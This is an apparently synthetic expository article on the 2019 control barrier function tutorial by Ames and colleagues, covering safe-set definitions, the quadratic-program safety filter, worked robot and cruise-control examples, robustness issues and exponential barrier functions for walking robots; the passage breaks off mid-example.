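# "Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications", the 2019 tutorial by Ames, Coogan, Egerstedt, Notomista, Sreenath and Tabuada

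## The 2019 paper and its definition of safety

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering machines by feedback. An engineer picks a set of acceptable states, such as every combination of speed and distance at which a car is not too close to the car ahead, and describes that set with a function. Limiting how fast the function may fall restricts the commands a controller may give, and a controller that stays within those limits never takes the machine out of the set. *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (Ames et al., 2019) is a twelve-page tutorial on the method.

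The six authors are Aaron Ames of Caltech; Samuel Coogan, Magnus Egerstedt and Gennaro Notomista of Georgia Tech; Koushil Sreenath of Berkeley; and Paulo Tabuada of UCLA. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in March 2019 and presented it at the European Control Conference in Naples that June. The conference version is on pages 3420 to 3431 of the proceedings.

The paper is largely a survey of its authors' own work. The main theorem comes from an earlier journal article by Ames, Tabuada and two co-authors, and 25 of the 56 references are by at least one of the paper's six authors. This does not weaken the theorems, but it does weaken the paper's historical account, which presents every earlier condition as leading up to the authors' own.

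### States, inputs and rates of change

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describe a system at one moment, and the input $u$ is what the controller commands. The tutorial treats systems of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where the dot means rate of change over time, $f$ describes how the system moves with the input at zero, and $g$ describes how the input acts in each state. Both $f$ and $g$ may be nonlinear, but $u$ enters only linearly. Engineers call such a system control-affine.

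A car that follows another is a convenient example. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, used it in 2014, in the conference paper that began this line of work. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $D$ the gap to the car ahead, $v_0$ that car's constant speed, and $u$ the force at the wheels. Then

$$\dot v = \frac{u - F_r(v)}{m}, \qquad \dot D = v_0 - v,$$

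with $m$ the mass and $F_r$ the drag, a quadratic function of speed. For their safety rule they took a rule of thumb: the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. In metres and seconds that comes to $D \ge 1.8v$. The function $h(x) = D - 1.8v$ is therefore zero or more exactly when the car keeps its distance.

How fast does $h$ change as the car moves? By the chain rule,

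$$\dot h(x,u) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u.$$

The two symbols on the right are Lie derivatives. $L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change with no input, and $L_g h$ is what each unit of input adds to that rate. For the car, $L_f h = v_0 - v + 1.8F_r/m$ and $L_g h = -1.8/m$, so increasing $u$ lowers $\dot h$. Any bound on $\dot h$ is therefore a linear inequality in $u$, which a computer can handle quickly.

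The paper models control barrier functions on an older tool, the Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system will settle at a target state. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If $V$ keeps falling along every motion, the system must approach the target. An engineer can check this from the sign of $\dot V$ at each state, without solving the equations of motion. A control Lyapunov function extends the idea to systems with an input. At every state, some input must achieve $\dot V \le -\gamma(V)$, where $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. For the car, the squared difference between its speed and the speed the driver has set is a control Lyapunov function, as long as the wheel force has no limit.

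### Safety and liveness

The tutorial opens with the distinction between safety and liveness from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) defined a safety property of a program as one that "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property as one that states that something must happen. In later restatements, including the tutorial's, safety means that "bad" things never happen and liveness means that "good" things eventually happen.

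In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer that can hold $b$ of them, and another takes them out. The safety claim is that the number of messages $n$ always satisfies $0 \le n \le b$. There are too many possible orders of execution to check each one, so Lamport attached assertions to the points of the program. He proved that the program starts in a state that satisfies them and that any single step from such a state leads to another such state, and the bound on $n$ follows. An argument with a barrier function works the same way, but in continuous time instead of steps.

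Ames and colleagues apply the distinction between liveness and safety to control. They count stability as liveness, because a stable system eventually reaches its target, and invariance as safety, because a system that starts inside an invariant set never leaves it. The match between stability and liveness is a little loose. Asymptotic stability, as textbooks define it, also requires a system that starts near the target to stay near it, which is a safety requirement, and the system may approach the target forever without reaching it. The paper relies on the match between invariance and safety, which is exact.

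The authors argue from this pairing that control theory has given safety "much less attention" than liveness. They cite the predominance of Lyapunov functions in the field but do not count papers, and their own history of invariance conditions goes back to the 1940s. Any neglect therefore seems to have been mostly in turning those conditions into controllers. They give two reasons why safety was getting more attention. Autonomous machines have to work in surroundings not mapped in advance, which makes safety harder to enforce, and control barrier functions let engineers reuse much of what they already know about control Lyapunov functions.

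The definition itself is short. An engineer chooses a continuously differentiable function $h$, and with it the safe set

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\},$$

whose boundary $\partial\mathcal{C}$ consists of the states where $h(x) = 0$. Once a feedback controller $u = k(x)$ is in place, the system has a unique solution $x(t)$ from each starting state $x_0$, over some longest interval of time $I(x_0)$. Under Definition 1 the set $\mathcal{C}$ is *forward invariant* if, for every $x_0$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the state $x(t)$ is in $\mathcal{C}$ for all $t$ in $I(x_0)$. The system is *safe with respect to* $\mathcal{C}$ if $\mathcal{C}$ is forward invariant.

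Under this definition, a car is safe only with respect to a set someone has chosen. A car that always satisfies $D \ge 1.8v$ is safe with respect to that set even while it drifts out of its lane. If the engineer takes $\mathcal{C}$ to be all possible states, every system is safe. The half-the-speedometer rule was one of several available, and Ames and colleagues picked it in 2014 because it was simple. Definition 1 also gives no guarantee for a system that starts outside $\mathcal{C}$, and it applies to the equations, so a real car with worse brakes than the model may still leave the set.

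### Conditions for invariance, 1942 to 2007

To check forward invariance straight from the definition, one would have to follow every trajectory from every starting state. A test on $\dot h$, state by state, would be far easier. The tutorial traces such tests back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo, whose theorem of 1942 it gives in this form, for a system without inputs:

$$\mathcal{C} \text{ is invariant} \iff \dot h(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in \partial\mathcal{C}.$$

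A trajectory can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where $h$ is zero, into the region where $h$ is negative.

The test is valid only if the gradient $\partial h/\partial x$ does not vanish on the boundary. For example, if $\dot x = -1$ and $h(x) = x^3$, the safe set is $x \ge 0$ and $\dot h = -3x^2$. At the boundary point $x = 0$, $\dot h$ is zero, so the system passes the test even though it immediately leaves the set.

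*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) shows that Nagumo's own results were more general. The first theorem applies to a closed set and uses no function $h$. From each point of the set, some solution can stay inside, at least for a short time, if and only if the set contains other points, arbitrarily close to that one, that lie almost exactly in the direction of motion. Nagumo assumed only that $f$ is continuous, so several solutions may start from the same point, and he therefore distinguished sets in which some solution stays from sets in which every solution stays. The tutorial assumes that $f$ and $g$ are locally Lipschitz (their steepness is bounded near any given state), which makes solutions unique and removes the distinction.

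Other mathematicians, including Bony and Brezis, rediscovered the condition around 1970, and engineers still start from it. *Flight Control with Operational Constraints* (2026), on keeping an aircraft's inputs and outputs within prescribed limits, begins its theoretical basis with Nagumo's theorem. *Characterizing Safety* (2019), which appeared a few months after the tutorial, returns to the relation between Nagumo's theorem and barrier functions and gives the minimum assumptions under which a differentiable barrier function can guarantee safety.

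Nagumo's condition is close to minimal as a test, but it has a weakness as a recipe for control because it places no requirement on the interior of the set. A controller designed around it is unrestricted until $h$ reaches zero and must then change course at once. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), the journal article behind the tutorial's main theorem, gives "invariance control" as an example. The control law in invariance control is discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary.

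The next step came from the verification of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, as when software switches a machine from one mode to another. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed looking for a function $B$ that is zero or less on the initial states, positive on the unsafe states, and unable to rise from one to the other because $\dot B \le 0$. Where should that last inequality hold? Their Theorem 1 asks for it only at states where $B(x) = 0$, much as Nagumo did. But those states shift with the very function one is searching for, which makes the search non-convex and therefore hard. Their Proposition 1 asks for the inequality at every state. A weighted average of two such certificates is then again a certificate, so convex optimization can find one, at least when polynomials describe the system.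 With $B = -h$, the condition is

$$\dot h(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x,$$

and here it is largely a computational convenience. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that it is more restrictive, and they use its solutions as a starting point in the search for a better certificate. They also warn that certificates are generally not easy to construct. The stricter version does have one further merit. The example with $x^3$ defeats Theorem 1 as they state it, with no proviso about the gradient, but it does not touch Proposition 1.

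Barrier Lyapunov functions, which Tee, Ge and Tay developed in a 2009 article, bring in the same strictness for a different reason. Here the designer wants stability and a limit on the state at once, and so asks for a $B$ that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

$$\dot B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

In *Adaptive control for parametric output feedback systems with output constraint*, for instance, Ren, Ge and colleagues (2009) kept a system's output within its limit by keeping such a function bounded. The approach makes every level set of $B$ invariant. These sets are nested, so a system that has entered a smaller one can never leave it, even though the states outside are just as safe. Ames and colleagues call the conditions "overly strong and conservative". Rahimi Nohooji and Voos (2024), in *Smooth Zone Barrier Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Constrained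 Control Systems*, also object that control effort in the traditional methods keeps rising as the state moves towards the constraint.

Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin had surveyed as early as 1990, supplied the idea of a *controlled invariant* set, one that a suitable controller can make invariant:

$$\text{for every } x_0 \in \mathcal{C} \text{ some control keeps } x(t) \in \mathcal{C}.$$

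The car example shows that this is a real restriction. Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second, 45 metres behind a car doing 15. It is exactly on the boundary of $D \ge 1.8v$, and to stay in the set it has to slow down by about 5.6 metres per second every second. If braking is limited to 0.3 g, as in the 2014 paper, the car can manage only about 2.9 (leaving out drag), and it leaves the set whatever the controller does. So with those brakes the rule of thumb does not describe a controlled invariant set. Even when a set is controlled invariant, knowing this does not give a formula for $u$. Aubin did give one condition for the whole of $\mathcal{C}$ that allows $h$ to fall, $\dot h \ge -h$, and "Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications" acknowledges it as a special case of its own condition.

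Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, gave the first definition of a "control barrier function", at a symposium in Pretoria. They extended the barrier certificate to systems with an input, a step that Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, liken to the way Eduardo Sontag had extended Lyapunov functions to control Lyapunov functions. In the tutorial's restatement, the condition is effectively

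$$\text{some } u \text{ gives } \dot h(x,u) \ge 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathcal{C} \text{ is invariant}.$$

This is a condition on inputs, so a controller can use it directly. But under it, $h$ still cannot decrease anywhere in the set. Romdlony and Jayawardhana combined barrier and control Lyapunov functions in work from 2014 and 2016 and reached the same inequality.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second with 300 metres between them, where the rule requires 45. The margin $h$ is 255 metres. At equal speeds $\dot h = -1.8\dot v$, so a controller that must keep $\dot h \ge 0$ cannot let the car behind speed up at all, and the margin can never fall below 255 metres. Ames and colleagues objected in 2014 that the usual condition stops a system from leaving a sub-level set of $B$ even when it would still be inside $\mathcal{C}$. They repeated the objection in the journal article, which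 appeared in print in 2017, calling such conditions "too restrictive" in the interior. In both papers they sought a condition that covers the whole set, as a smooth controller requires, but still lets $h$ fall where there is room, more and more slowly as the system nears the boundary.

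## The control barrier function condition and the safety filter

The condition that Ames and colleagues adopted ties the rate at which $h$ may fall to the margin that is left. Their Definition 2 takes a continuously differentiable $h$ on a region $D$ that contains the safe set $\mathcal{C}$. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if there is a function $\alpha$ such that

$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in D.$$

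Here $U$ is the set of inputs the machine can deliver, and the supremum is the largest rate of change of $h$ that those inputs can achieve. The function $\alpha$ is an extended class $\mathcal{K}_\infty$ function, which means that it is strictly increasing on the whole real line and $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = ah$ with a positive constant $a$.

The function $\alpha$ limits how fast $h$ can fall. Deep inside the safe set, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so $h$ may fall fast. The limit tightens as the margin shrinks, and at $h = 0$ it becomes $\dot h \ge 0$, which is Nagumo's condition. Outside the set, $h$ is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so $h$ has to rise. With $\alpha(h) = ah$, the margin satisfies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-at}$, so a system that starts with some margin always has some left. For the two cars 300 metres apart, $\alpha(h) =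 0.1h$ lets the car behind accelerate at up to 14 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car can achieve.

Definition 2 requires only that some input satisfies the condition at each state. If inputs have no limits and $L_g h$ is never zero, such an input always exists, as Xu and colleagues note, because a large enough input of the right sign outweighs any $L_f h$. The definition is therefore restrictive only where inputs are limited or have no immediate effect on $h$.

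### Two theorems

The set $K_{\text{cbf}}(x)$ contains the inputs $u$ in $U$ that satisfy $L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$. The main result, Theorem 2, is that if $h$ is a CBF on $D$ and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of $\mathcal{C}$, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that always takes $u$ from $K_{\text{cbf}}(x)$ makes $\mathcal{C}$ safe. Such a controller also makes $\mathcal{C}$ asymptotically stable in $D$, so a system that starts outside the set but near it approaches the set.

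Safety follows from Nagumo's theorem, which applies at the boundary, where $\alpha(h) = 0$. For the second claim, Xu and colleagues build a Lyapunov function that is zero on $\mathcal{C}$ and equal to $-h$ outside it. Outside the set, its rate of change is at most $\alpha(h)$, which is negative there, so the function keeps decreasing. They also assume that $D$ is open, and that either $\mathcal{C}$ is bounded or solutions exist for all time. In practice, noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of the set, and the same controller then brings it back. Ames and colleagues usually prefer $h$ because the functions used in the 2014 version of the theory grow to infinity at the boundary and have no meaning beyond it.

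The earlier journal article omitted the gradient condition, although its proof relied on it. Without that condition, the earlier counterexample $\dot x = -1$, $h = x^3$ satisfies the CBF inequality with $\alpha(r) = 3r^{2/3}$ but still leaves the safe set. This $\alpha$ is infinitely steep at zero, and Xu and colleagues exclude such functions by requiring $\alpha$ to be locally Lipschitz.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Suppose that $\mathcal{C}$ is compact (closed and bounded), that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on its boundary, and that some controller keeps the system in $\mathcal{C}$. Then $h$, restricted to $\mathcal{C}$, is a CBF. The proof considers the fastest rate at which $h$ falls under that controller, over all states with $0 \le h(x) \le r$. This rate is finite because $\mathcal{C}$ is compact, it never decreases as $r$ grows, and by Nagumo's theorem it is at most zero at $r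 = 0$. Any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero and lies above this rate for $r > 0$ can serve as $\alpha$.

Ames and colleagues conclude that the condition is "minimally restrictive". This is true as long as $\alpha$ is left open. Once an engineer fixes $\alpha$, the condition is stricter and excludes some safe controllers.

### The filter

Most machines already have a controller $k(x)$ that someone has tuned for performance. The safety filter leaves it in place and corrects its commands. At each moment it solves

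$$u(x) = \underset{u \in \mathbb{R}^m}{\text{argmin}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

that is, it finds the input closest to the nominal one among those that meet the CBF condition. The cost is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, and the paper labels it the CBF-QP. With one constraint and no input limits it has a formula for a solution. Let

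$$\eta(x) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,k(x) + \alpha(h(x)),$$

the "nominal CBF margin" in the terms of *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026). Then

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} k(x) & \text{if } \eta(x) \ge 0,\\[4pt] k(x) - \dfrac{\eta(x)}{\|L_g h(x)\|^2}\,L_g h(x)^{\top} & \text{if } \eta(x) < 0.\end{cases}$$

The filter leaves a safe nominal command unchanged and moves an unsafe one to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted region. Xu and colleagues proved that, for $k = 0$, the filtered command is locally Lipschitz, as Theorem 2 requires, wherever $L_g h$ is not zero. The formula is not enough when each input has limits, but *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Mayank S., 2026) gives an exact procedure that ends after a known number of steps.

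Suppose a robot moves along a line at whatever velocity $u$ the controller commands, and there is a wall at 10 metres. Take $h = 10 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = h$. Here $L_f h = 0$ and $L_g h = -1$, and the condition reduces to

$$u \le 10 - x.$$

Suppose the nominal controller commands 3 metres per second towards the wall. At $x = 5$ the limit is 5 metres per second, so the command passes unchanged. From $x = 7$ onwards the filter intervenes. At $x = 8$ it cuts the speed to 2 metres per second, and the robot's distance to the wall then shrinks by a factor of $e$ every second. If the robot is pushed to $x = 11$, the filter commands a retreat at 1 metre per second. The older requirement that $h$ never decrease would impose $u \le 0$ everywhere, so the robot could not approach the wall from any distance.

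The function $\alpha$ determines how late the filter acts. With $\alpha(h) = 3h$ the robot keeps moving at 3 metres per second until $x = 9$; with $\alpha(h) = h/2$ it starts to slow at $x = 4$. All three versions are safe in theory, but the steepest, which interferes least, also leaves the least room for error.

### Combining safety with a goal

An engineer who has no nominal controller can put a control Lyapunov function (CLF) $V$ in its place. The resulting CLF-CBF QP chooses the input together with an extra number $\delta$:

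$$\begin{aligned} \underset{(u,\,\delta)}{\text{argmin}}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}u^{\top}H(x)u + p\,\delta^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)\,u \le -\gamma(V(x)) + \delta,\\ & L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)). \end{aligned}$$

The positive definite matrix $H$ weights the inputs. The number $\delta$, which appears only in the stability constraint, measures how far the controller falls short of the required progress towards the target, and $p$ sets the penalty for falling short.

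The program needs $\delta$ because the two constraints can contradict each other. Suppose the robot's target is at $x = 12$, behind the wall, with $V = (x - 12)^2$ and $\gamma(V) = V$. Stability then requires $u \ge (12 - x)/2$ and safety requires $u \le 10 - x$. Beyond $x = 8$ no velocity meets both. At $x = 9$, the robot would have to move at 1.5 metres per second or more to satisfy the first and at 1 or less to satisfy the second. With $\delta$ in the program there is always a solution. For $H = p = 1$, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and $\delta$ is 3. Relaxing the safety constraint instead would also make the program solvable, but it would let the robot drive into the wall.

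Xu and colleagues motivate the arrangement with adaptive cruise control. A driver sets a speed, a slower car appears ahead, and the controller gives up the set speed until the road clears. The combined design by Romdlony and Jayawardhana could not handle conflicts between the two requirements. Because $p$ is finite, the relaxed program accepts a small $\delta$ even where there is no conflict, so the proof that the system reaches its target no longer applies without modification.

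### Errors in the model, the measurements and the timing

Theorem 2 assumes that $f$ and $g$ describe the machine exactly, that the controller has access to the state, and that it updates the input continuously, but no real machine meets these assumptions.

A small error in the model does limited damage. Suppose the floor slopes and the robot drifts towards the wall at 0.2 metres per second on top of its commanded velocity. Under $u = 10 - x$ it comes to rest at 10.2 metres instead of 10. More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that under a small bounded disturbance the system converges to a slightly enlarged set, $h \ge -\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ grows with the bound on the disturbance. An engineer who knows the bound can build it into the condition, here by requiring $u \le 9.8 - x$. The full margin is more cautious than necessary away from the boundary, so Garg, Usevitch and colleagues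 (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, let it shrink as the distance from the boundary grows. Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, tie the margin to the error of an estimator that learns the unknown parameters during operation, so the filter can become less cautious as the estimates improve.

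Errors in the state are harder to dismiss. Garg and colleagues had a quadrotor fly a figure of eight that led through a physical barrier, using position estimates from a Kalman filter, a standard estimator. Under the ordinary CBF-QP, the quadrotor slowed down as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it. Their alternative requires an input that is safe for every state compatible with the current estimate, and the quadrotor stayed clear of the barrier when it used this method. For the robot at the wall, if its position is known to within 10 centimetres, this means $u \le 9.9 - \hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the estimate. In general, such an input may be difficult to find, or may not exist if the estimate is poor.

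Computers also hold each command constant until the next update. With $\alpha(h) = 3h$, the robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second when it is half a metre from the wall. If the next update comes half a second later, the robot has gone 25 centimetres too far, although it satisfied the condition when it was checked. The usual remedy is to tighten the condition by a bound on what can happen between updates, but a loose bound restricts the system more than necessary. Garg and colleagues compared several bounds for a simulated wheeled robot that updates ten times a second. An earlier bound shrank the safe set by up to $1.2 \times 10^{42}$ units, which rules out any movement near the obstacle. Their best bound shrank it by 0.013 units, and by a hundredth of that at a hundred updates a second. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu,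 Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the approach to constraints that the input affects only indirectly, and to tasks with deadlines.

### Getting stuck

A robot that stands still forever is safe by Definition 1, and a filter can cause this. If a round obstacle lies exactly between a robot and its goal, the nominal command points straight at the obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the command that leads into it, which is the whole command, so the robot stops. This matters little in practice if the pull toward the goal is equally strong in all directions, because the slightest nudge then sends the robot around the obstacle.

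*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that the resting point can also be stable, so a small push does not free the robot. In its example, a robot in the plane follows $\dot x = u$ under the CLF-CBF QP. The goal is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$. The Lyapunov function $V = \tfrac12(6x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ makes the robot correct its sideways error first, so it lines up above the obstacle and stops at the top, at $(0, 4.5)$. There the level curve of $V$ bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge, so a step along the edge in either direction raises $V$, and the controller reverses it. Even a robot that starts well away from the obstacle, at $(4, 4)$, never reaches the goal.

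Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied the plain filter around a nominal controller that would always reach its target without the filter. They found that unwanted resting points lie only on the boundary of the safe set and that their positions do not depend on $h$ or $\alpha$, so retuning $\alpha$ cannot remove them. In the plane, a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of them, and therefore at least one. If there is only one, it is a saddle point, and only robots that start on a particular curve converge to it. But for one non-convex obstacle they found stable resting points under every stabilising nominal controller. The CLF-CBF QP can also add resting points in the interior, where the system's drift cancels the control input from the relaxed CLF constraint.

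As a remedy, Reis and colleagues rotate the Lyapunov function as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the direction into the obstacle. They proved that this leaves no resting points on the boundary, but not that the robot always reaches the goal. In their simulations, it did so from every starting point they had used before. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) proposes a different modification of the quadratic program, and Krishnamurthy and Khorrami list two more recent families of fixes.

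The trouble arises partly because the filter optimises only the present moment. Garg and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crossing, and a conventional filter braked both to a standstill. With a barrier function that predicts the cars' paths a short time ahead, one car sped up, the other slowed down, and both got through. Computing each step took about 6 milliseconds with this method, compared with 1 for the conventional filter and 400 for a controller that plans the whole manoeuvre.

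### Safe sets without a barrier function

Theorem 3 covers compact sets only, and neither $D \ge 1.8v$ for the car nor $x \le 10$ for the robot is bounded. In those two cases it makes no difference, because $L_g h$ is never zero. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give an example where it does:

$$\dot x = xy + 1, \qquad \dot y = -y + u, \qquad h(x, y) = x.$$

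At the boundary $x = 0$, the system moves inwards at speed 1 whatever the input, so the set $x \ge 0$ is safe. But at $x = 1$, the rate of change of $h$ is $y + 1$, which has no lower bound as $y$ decreases, while $-\alpha(1)$ is fixed, so no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition and $h$ is not a CBF.

The function $e^y x$ describes the same set, and with $u = 0$ its rate of change is $e^y$, which is always positive, so it is a CBF for any $\alpha$. The problem here is therefore the choice of function, not the set. Mestres and Cortés prove that some CBF exists for a broad class of safe sets, including those where the system, the set and a safe controller all have polynomial descriptions. They also define a looser kind of CBF that exists for every safe set. However, they warn that a CBF does not guarantee a corresponding Lipschitz controller, which Theorem 2 requires.

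de Sa and Ames (March 2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, start from a fact about continuous vector fields on compact sets. If the set's Euler characteristic is not zero, a field that nowhere points outwards at the boundary must vanish somewhere. (The Euler characteristic is a number that depends only on a set's overall shape. It is 1 for a disc and 0 for a ring.) In one of their examples, the system is $\dot x = x + u$ in the plane, the input must always have length exactly 1, and the safe set is the unit disc. The function $1 - \|x\|^2$ is a CBF, since an input that points at the centre always works, but no continuous controller can keep the system in the disc. On the boundary the input has to point straight at the centre, and a field of unit vectors that does so cannot be extended continuously to the whole disc.

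Their second example is a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. They prove that no *strict* CBF, meaning one that satisfies the inequality with a margin, exists for any safe set of orientations with a nonzero Euler characteristic. Ordinary CBFs do exist, because the satellite stays where it is with zero input. But no continuous controller can enforce the CBF condition outside the set as well, so the second half of Theorem 2, the return to the set after a disturbance, cannot be guaranteed. De Sa and Ames suggest using such results to check a proposed safe set before starting a computer search for a barrier function.

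## Building barrier functions for robots: four demonstrations

Theorem 2 assumes a function $h$ that satisfies the CBF condition. An engineer usually starts with only a limit, such as a wall or a maximum tilt, and writes down a function that is positive on the permitted side of it. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins* (2024) calls this a "candidate" CBF. Candidates are common in practice and can work well after tuning, but at some states the quadratic program may have no solution, which leaves the filter without a command to send. Ames and colleagues describe several ways to turn a limit into a valid CBF, with demonstrations on a walking robot, small wheeled robots, a Segway and a team of robots that share an area.

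### Position limits and stepping stones

The robot in the earlier wall example could change its velocity instantly. A real robot has mass, and its motors produce a force, so suppose now that $u$ is an acceleration, with $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = u$. The wall is still at 10 metres, so $h = 10 - x$. Then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain $u$, so the filter cannot satisfy the CBF condition by changing $u$. The input first appears in the second derivative, $\ddot h = -u$. The number of times $h$ must be differentiated before $u$ appears is its *relative degree*, which is 2 here. The same happens with most position limits in robotics.

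Koushil Sreenath's main contribution to the tutorial is the exponential CBF, a method for such limits that Sreenath and Quan Nguyen introduced in 2016. A year earlier, Wu and Sreenath had handled position limits of relative degree 2. Hsu, Xu and Ames had proposed a backstepping method for any relative degree, but according to the tutorial nobody had tried it above 2.

The method works in two steps. The engineer picks a positive decay rate $p_1$ and defines $\nu_1 = \dot h + p_1 h$. As long as $\nu_1 \ge 0$, $h$ satisfies the ordinary condition $\dot h \ge -p_1 h$ and cannot become negative. Since $\nu_1$ contains the velocity, its rate of change contains the input, so the engineer can impose a CBF condition on $\nu_1$ with a second positive rate $p_2$. Written out, $\dot\nu_1 + p_2\nu_1 \ge 0$ is

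$$\ddot h + (p_1 + p_2)\,\dot h + p_1 p_2\, h \ge 0,$$

which is again linear in $u$ and fits into the same quadratic program. For a higher relative degree, the engineer repeats the step. Choosing the rates is a familiar task called pole placement, with the extra requirement that they be real, because with complex rates $h$ could oscillate through zero.

The guarantee also requires $\nu_1$ to be non-negative when the system starts. Suppose the robot is at $x = 8$ and moves towards the wall at 3 metres per second. Then $h = 2$ and $\dot h = -3$, so $p_1$ must be at least 1.5. If both rates are 1 and the robot brakes exactly as hard as the inequality requires, then $h(t) = (2 - t)e^{-t}$, and the robot hits the wall after two seconds at 14 centimetres per second, even though it has satisfied the inequality the whole time. With both rates at 1.5, $h(t) = 2e^{-1.5t}$ and the robot never reaches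 the wall.

The filter therefore protects only the states where both $h$ and $\nu_1$ are non-negative, not all of $\mathcal{C}$, as *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) emphasises. *High Order Control Barrier Functions* (2023) generalises the method by replacing the constant rates with class $\mathcal{K}$ functions, but the method still protects only an intersection of sets.

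The tutorial also assumes that the input affects $\ddot h$ at every state. In *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that this can fail even for "seemingly benign" constraints. For example, a robot might have to stay in a round room with a radius of 5 metres, with $h = 25 - \|p\|^2$, where $p$ is its position relative to the centre. At the centre, $\ddot h = -2\|v\|^2$ whatever force the robot applies. With both rates at 1.5, the condition is $56.25 - 2\|v\|^2 \ge 0$. If the robot crosses the centre faster than 5.3 metres per second, no force satisfies the condition, even though the wall is 5 metres away. Ong and colleagues let the quadratic program choose a multiplier for $\alpha$ along with the input. The multiplier has no effect at the boundary, where $\alpha$ is zero, so the set stays invariant. Their definition assumes unlimited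 inputs.

In *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions* (2016), Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues applied exponential CBFs to DURUS, a humanoid robot from SRI International with 15 motorised joints. The robot has to put its foot on a small stone at every step, and may fall if it misses by a few centimetres. The foothold requirement applies only at landing, but a barrier function constrains every moment, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced the requirement with a geometric rule for the whole step.

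The rule uses two circles. The outer one has its centre on the ground behind the standing foot and meets the ground in front at the far edge of the next foothold. The inner one has its centre below the ground and passes through the standing foot and the near edge of the foothold. If the moving foot stays inside the outer circle and outside the inner one, it can come down in front of the standing foot only on the foothold. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ as the foot's distances from the two centres, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the radii, the barriers are

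$$h_1 = R_1 - d_1, \qquad h_2 = d_2 - R_2.$$

Both have relative degree 2, because the motors produce torques.

The tests were simulations of a model with 23 degrees of freedom, walking at 0.6 metres per second. Each foothold allowed an error of 2.5 centimetres either way, and its distance changed at random from step to step. The usual step was 36.6 centimetres long, and the controller handled steps from 22 to 50 centimetres. Varying the step width as well required two more circles and narrowed the range of lengths to between 24 and 47 centimetres. The barriers guarantee where a foot lands but not that the robot can take the next step, and beyond these ranges the robot finished a step too far from its usual gait to continue.

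The tutorial reproduces the simulation with varying step lengths but shows no walking experiments on hardware. Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues later studied the stepping-stone problem on a real biped in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021).

### Limited brakes and small robots in a lane

Nguyen and Hereid's team warned that the quadratic program could become infeasible when the motors reached their torque limits. The wall example has the same problem. At $x = 8$ and 3 metres per second, with both rates at 1.5, the exponential condition is

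$$u \le 2.25h - 3v = -4.5.$$

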